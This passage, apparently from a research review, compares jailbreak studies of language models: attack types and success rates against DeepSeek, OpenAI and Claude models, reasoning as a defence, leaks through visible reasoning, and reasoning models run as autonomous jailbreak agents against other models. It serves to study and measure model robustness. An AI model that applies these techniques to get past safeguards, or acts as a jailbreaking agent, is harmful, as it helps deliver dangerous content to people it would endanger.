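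Other groups confirmed that R1 was easy to break but disagreed about how unusual it was. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) argued that anyone could easily use fine-tuning to remove the guardrails of R1, other open-weight models and the leading commercial models that allow it, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a model can be vulnerable to it and still resist jailbreak prompts.

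NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, reports that a revised version of R1 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US reference models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US agency NIST that ran the test, called this version DeepSeek's most secure model. The success of a common technique supports the view that an elaborate search was unnecessary against R1.

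The gap may partly reflect how CAISI ran the models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the testers ran the models' weights locally rather than using the vendors' services. They presumably could not do this with GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public, so the test may have compared DeepSeek's models without outside filters to US models that had them. The announcement also openly sided with the US in its competition with China, with the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

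A test from May 2026 avoids the problem of missing filters because the researchers attacked DeepSeek through its official service. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. V4-Pro refused every harmful request that they put to it directly, in areas including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried three kinds of attack:

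| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model | 100% | 15 minutes |
| A false claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes |
| A fake safety assessment placed at the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes |

The public jailbreak worked without changes, and V4-Pro kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. Struppek and colleagues point out that an attacker can reuse one fixed prompt for many requests, and that developers cannot patch downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Against such a model, an attacker gains little from a search that writes hundreds of prompts for each request.

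This weakness matters more as the models improve. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, appeared potentially more robust to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

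### More reasoning as a defence

The result on o1-preview also bears on some researchers' hope that models will become safer if they reason more before answering. In the conference version of their paper, Sabbaghi and colleagues object that such defences overlook attackers who also reason. They called this a "fundamental oversight" in the first version.

The objection does not apply to the main study of this defence, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025). The study tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini at different levels of reasoning effort, and one of the attackers was a reasoning model. It wrote an attack, received a description of the target's response, reasoned about the failure and tried again, up to 25 times. The design resembles PAIR, but the attacker could choose any strategy.

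Many of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one, the target had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text. The attacker used that block to try to make the target output 42, add one to the answer or multiply the answer by seven. As the target did more reasoning, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero. More reasoning also helped against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in web pages. Zaremba and colleagues had not trained the models to resist these attacks.

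When the reasoning attacker sought harmful information, however, it succeeded within a few attempts no matter how much reasoning the target did. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the automated grader and the target's policies. The attacker often removed the harmful intent from a request and asked for related information that has legitimate uses. The target could answer without breaking its rules, but the grader compared the answer with the original request and counted it as a success.

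This explanation is plausible, but it makes the result hard to interpret. If the answers were harmless, the grader was wrong and the defence may have held, but if they were useful for the original purpose, the policy had a gap that more reasoning could not close. The 56% on o1-preview is less affected by this problem because three experts had to agree that each reply was a detailed and direct answer to the harmful request. But the experts, like the grader, judged replies against the request rather than OpenAI's policy, so some of the jailbreaks they counted may be answers that the policy allowed.

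Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 human testers to attack o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was doing. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels. The researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
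| Success of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

More reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts a tester needed. It also nearly halved the success of borrowed prompts, with most of that improvement appearing by the third level. This helps, but doubling the attempts is a much smaller obstacle for an automated attack that can send 240 prompts per request.

Sabbaghi and colleagues did not vary o1-preview's reasoning effort, so their experiment cannot show whether more reasoning would have lowered the 56%. They could have tested this by sending the same prompts at several effort levels, as Zaremba and colleagues did with their human testers' prompts. The attack did show that prompts developed against three small models without this kind of reasoning could often defeat o1-preview.

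An attacker can also interfere with the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and become easier to attack, although o1-preview resisted it much better. They also found that unusually long reasoning was often associated with more successful attacks, apparently because the model was stuck in unproductive loops. More reasoning helps on average, but a developer cannot assume that the model will always use it well.

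### When attackers can see the reasoning

OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from users, whereas R1's is visible. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) examined how much this matters in 12 open-weight reasoning models, including smaller versions of R1. They set limits on the reasoning of 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting it off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early.

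When Wu and colleagues judged only the final answers, longer reasoning helped against two kinds of attack. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time at the shortest reasoning limit and 75% at the longest. How often it protected a secret in its own instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. But longer reasoning made little difference to whether models refused harmful requests, the task closest to jailbreaking. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit. Like Zaremba and colleagues, Wu and colleagues suggest this is because harmful requests are often ambiguous.

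The benefit reversed when they judged the visible reasoning instead. They argue that each token of reasoning is another chance to reveal something harmful, so the risk grows with length, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. If each token carries a risk of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one lapse is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The assumption that every token carries some minimum risk is doubtful, but the experiments showed the same trend. On planted instructions, the score of a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20% to 40%.

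The practical risk depends on what the attacker wants. As Wu and colleagues point out, someone who plants instructions in a document usually cares about the model's final action, so a lapse in the reasoning may not matter. But a secret that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked, and harmful instructions there can be useful even if the model then refuses. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that R1's reasoning raised greater safety concerns than its final answers.

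Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk without removing it. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use outside tools while it reasons may also take a harmful action before it gives an answer. In a simulation of such tools, how often one model avoided unsafe actions fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. That model had no real tools, so the size of the effect in commercial systems is uncertain.

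## Later studies of reasoning attackers and search

Other groups have since tested two ideas behind *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*: that even a strong reasoning model needs feedback from the loss to break well-defended targets, and that guided search uses its attempts better than independent sampling. None of them ran the loss-guided method itself, so their results are only indirect evidence about it.

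### Strong attackers without the loss

The claim about reasoning models is based on runs in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote the prompts for PAIR. Those runs used a different attacker and a different method from the loss-guided search, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the loss. To do that, Sabbaghi and colleagues would have had to run R1 in their own search with and without the loss.

R1's performance in PAIR is also puzzling. It did no better than the weaker Mixtral, but Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that stronger models usually make better attackers. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. They used PAIR and TAP, as well as Crescendo, which leads up to a harmful request over several turns, and PAP, which rewrites the request using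 a persuasion technique.

An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the attacker's score a and the target's score t:

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The median fit across targets, leaving out a few unusually robust early Llama models, was

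logit(success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

By this formula, an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro would succeed on about 71% of requests against a target that scores 38%. It would succeed on about 8% if the scores were swapped, and on 31% if both models had the same score.

The R1 result also looks odd under the formula. Mixtral scored 40% and the best attacker in the study scored 62%, a difference that multiplies the odds of success by about 4.7. That would raise PAIR's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 20% to 54%, but R1 achieved 16%. This is only a rough guide, because the curve uses the best of the four attacks for each pair, the link with capability was weaker for PAIR alone, and none of the study's attackers was a reasoning model.

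One possible explanation is that R1 sometimes refused to write attacks. Safety-trained models often do, so Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples. Sabbaghi and colleagues do not report doing the same to R1, or how often it refused.

A stronger judge didn't help the attacker much. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the judge that scored the replies during the attack. Stronger judges were better at picking the most promising prompt, but the share of requests for which at least one of the 25 prompts jailbroke the model stayed nearly constant. This fits the view that a judge's verdict carries too little information to guide a search, but it could also mean that PAIR succeeds mainly by making many attempts and that feedback of any kind adds little.

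### What a 97% success rate counts

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, gave four reasoning models only written instructions. Each model held ten-turn conversations with nine targets about 70 harmful requests. The targets could see the whole conversation, whereas a target in PAIR sees one prompt at a time. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Only a 5, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

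They report an overall success rate of 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 requests reached the top score with at least one pair of attacker and target. The rates for individual models are mostly much lower:

| Models counted | Conversations per request | Requests with a top score |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers and targets | 36 | 97.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 as attacker | 9 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini as attacker | 9 | 87.14% |
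| Gemini 2.5 Flash as attacker | 9 | 71.43% |
| Qwen3 235B as attacker | 9 | 12.86% |
| DeepSeek-V3 as target | 4 | 90% |
| GPT-4o as target | 4 | 61.43% |
| o4-mini as target | 4 | 34.29% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet as target | 4 | 2.86% |

With 36 conversations per request, a high overall success rate is easy to reach. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success, 9.4% would be enough to break 97% of requests. The share of individual replies with a top score was even lower, from 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime.

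Most of the apparent conflict with the R1 experiment therefore comes from the easier targets. Four reasoning attackers together broke Claude 4 Sonnet on only 3% of requests and o4-mini on 34%, and these are later models from the companies that made the two targets in the R1 experiment. The rates still can't be compared directly, because the requests, the scoring and the form of the attack all differ. Hagendorff and colleagues also decline to compare their rate with those of other studies.

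Reasoning models reached 34% on o4-mini, a fairly resistant target, without the loss, so the loss is not strictly necessary, though it may still help. Reasoning ability was not sufficient, because Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target, or confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. R1 sometimes started refusing once it recognised that it had succeeded, which makes refusals a more plausible explanation for its poor results in PAIR.

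### Search against plain sampling

Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that best-of-N sampling can miss solutions that need gradual improvement, but they did not run the equal-budget comparison that would test this. Their closest experiment used misordered feedback, and the attack still worked about half the time. The first round of every search is also plain sampling because there is no feedback yet, so the loss does not contribute to any jailbreak found in that round.

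In *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, Liu and Xiao (2025) compared sampling and search in a different attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, which draws on a library of strategies it built beforehand. The original version writes one prompt per turn. Their best-of-N version writes several from the same strategies and keeps the one that a judge model scores highest. Their beam search version tries combinations of strategies and keeps a fixed number of the best (the beam width) to expand further. They used DeepSeek-R1 as both attacker and judge and tested on all 400 HarmBench requests.

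| Target | One prompt | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Beam width 2 | Beam width 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 68.1% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.9% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| o4-mini | 21.2% | 24.9% | 26.1% | 26.8% | 33.7% |

The widest beam search did best on every target, but it tried at least nine times as many prompts per turn as best of 8. It starts with eight strategies from a pool of at least nine, then combines each one with every other strategy in the pool, which makes at least 8 + 8 × 8 = 72 prompts. On the two Llama models, its lead was about two points, which is within sampling error. Its lead of 7.6 points on o4-mini is probably real, but the extra prompts could account for it.

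By the same calculation, a beam width of two needs at least six prompts per turn, yet it trailed best of 4 by more than ten points on both Llama models. On o4-mini it scored slightly higher than best of 4. Combining strategies may therefore help against a resistant target, while several attempts at the same strategies worked better on easier ones.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Liu and Xiao also worked on, allowed every method 120 prompts per request, except for a single-attempt baseline. It tested sampling, search, and a method that changes the attacker model during the attack. After each batch of prompts, this method adjusts a small set of added weights to make the attacker more likely to write prompts like the highest-scoring ones. It discards the changes before the next request. The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the table averages the results over three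 attacker setups.

| Target | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | Best-of-N | Red-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

Independent sampling's reported scores were much higher than those of PAIR and TAP, but the PAIR and TAP scores look suspiciously low. On Llama-3-8B, TAP did slightly worse with 120 attempts than the attacker did with one. Sabbaghi and colleagues found that PAIR and TAP-T reached about 20% on that target, even with the weak Vicuna as attacker.

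Part of the gap may come from how each method chooses its final prompt. Hu and colleagues appear to score only that prompt, not every prompt the method tried, so a method with a weak judge could find a working prompt and fail to choose it. Panfilov and colleagues found that the judge strongly affects this choice. Their study also contradicts the ranking. With about 25 attempts each, PAIR and TAP did better overall than the study's version of PAP, which uses no feedback, although PAP was often better against well-defended targets.

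The comparison between Best-of-N and Red-TTT is more convincing because both start from the same attacker and differ only in whether it learns during the attack. Learning helped in all 12 combinations of target and setup, by 9 to 23 points. In one setup, on Llama-3-8B, the attacker without learning needed about 17 times as many samples to match Red-TTT. Red-TTT's training reward used the same HarmBench classifier that judged success, which could have inflated its score. But when the researchers rescored that setup's replies with a separate judge, the methods ranked in the same order.

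Red-TTT also supports part of the argument for the loss. Hu and colleagues, too, reject yes/no verdicts as uninformative on hard requests, and use a graded score based partly on the HarmBench classifier's confidence that a reply is harmful. When they removed the classifier from the score, success on Llama-3-8B fell from 66% to 46% in the setup they examined, slightly below plain sampling at 49%. So a graded signal seems to matter, but an attacker can get one from the text of the replies without access to the target's probabilities.

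### Tests on recent models

In the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco tested three Claude models from Anthropic on 7,826 harmful requests. TAP was the strongest attack against all three:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (incomplete runs) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
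| PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Franco calls these rates per attempt, but for TAP an attempt is a complete search on one request, so the TAP figures are rates per request, like those of Sabbaghi and colleagues. The figures for fixed disguises are not, because the test tried six disguises on each request and counted each as a separate attempt. If every success against Opus 4.8 came from a different request, the rate per request would be about 1%, six times the published figure.

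Even the TAP rates aren't comparable with earlier ones for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The search was small, only three levels deep with at most four prompts kept at each level. The requests were also different, and an attack counted as a success only if four out of five judge models agreed. For TAP and PAP combined, Opus 4.8's rate was 10.4% if one judge was enough, 5.8% if four had to agree and 1.4% if all five did. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule, but whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 had the lower rate depended on how many judges had to agree.

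Fable 5 does better under TAP largely because it often returns no reply. Across TAP and PAP, it replied to 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the TAP attempts that got a reply, the success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that the models differ less in their resistance to search than the main figures suggest. But the unadjusted rates are the better measure of what an attacker can achieve, because an attack also fails when it gets no reply, and a model that answers only the milder requests will have a different mix of replies.

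The results also suggest that long searches add little against these models. About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step. Against Fable 5.1, PAP's single persuasive rewrite did nearly as well as TAP's full tree search. It is less clear that Fable 5.1 is weaker than Fable 5, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1.

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with attacks that adapt over several turns. Against five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, 2% to 4% of single prompts and 11% to 16% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the success rate rose from 18% with single prompts to 73% with multi-turn attacks. Amazon's three Nova models were more vulnerable to single prompts than to multi-turn attacks, with rates of 64% and 29% for Nova Lite.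 A low success rate for single prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model will withstand a persistent attacker. However, the two tests used different sets of attacks, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone.

These rates are per attempt, so they can't be compared with a rate per request. Multi-turn attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 11.16% of the time, and the test averaged about 4.8 attacks per conversation. At least one attack would succeed in 43% of conversations if attacks succeeded independently, but in only 11% if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together.
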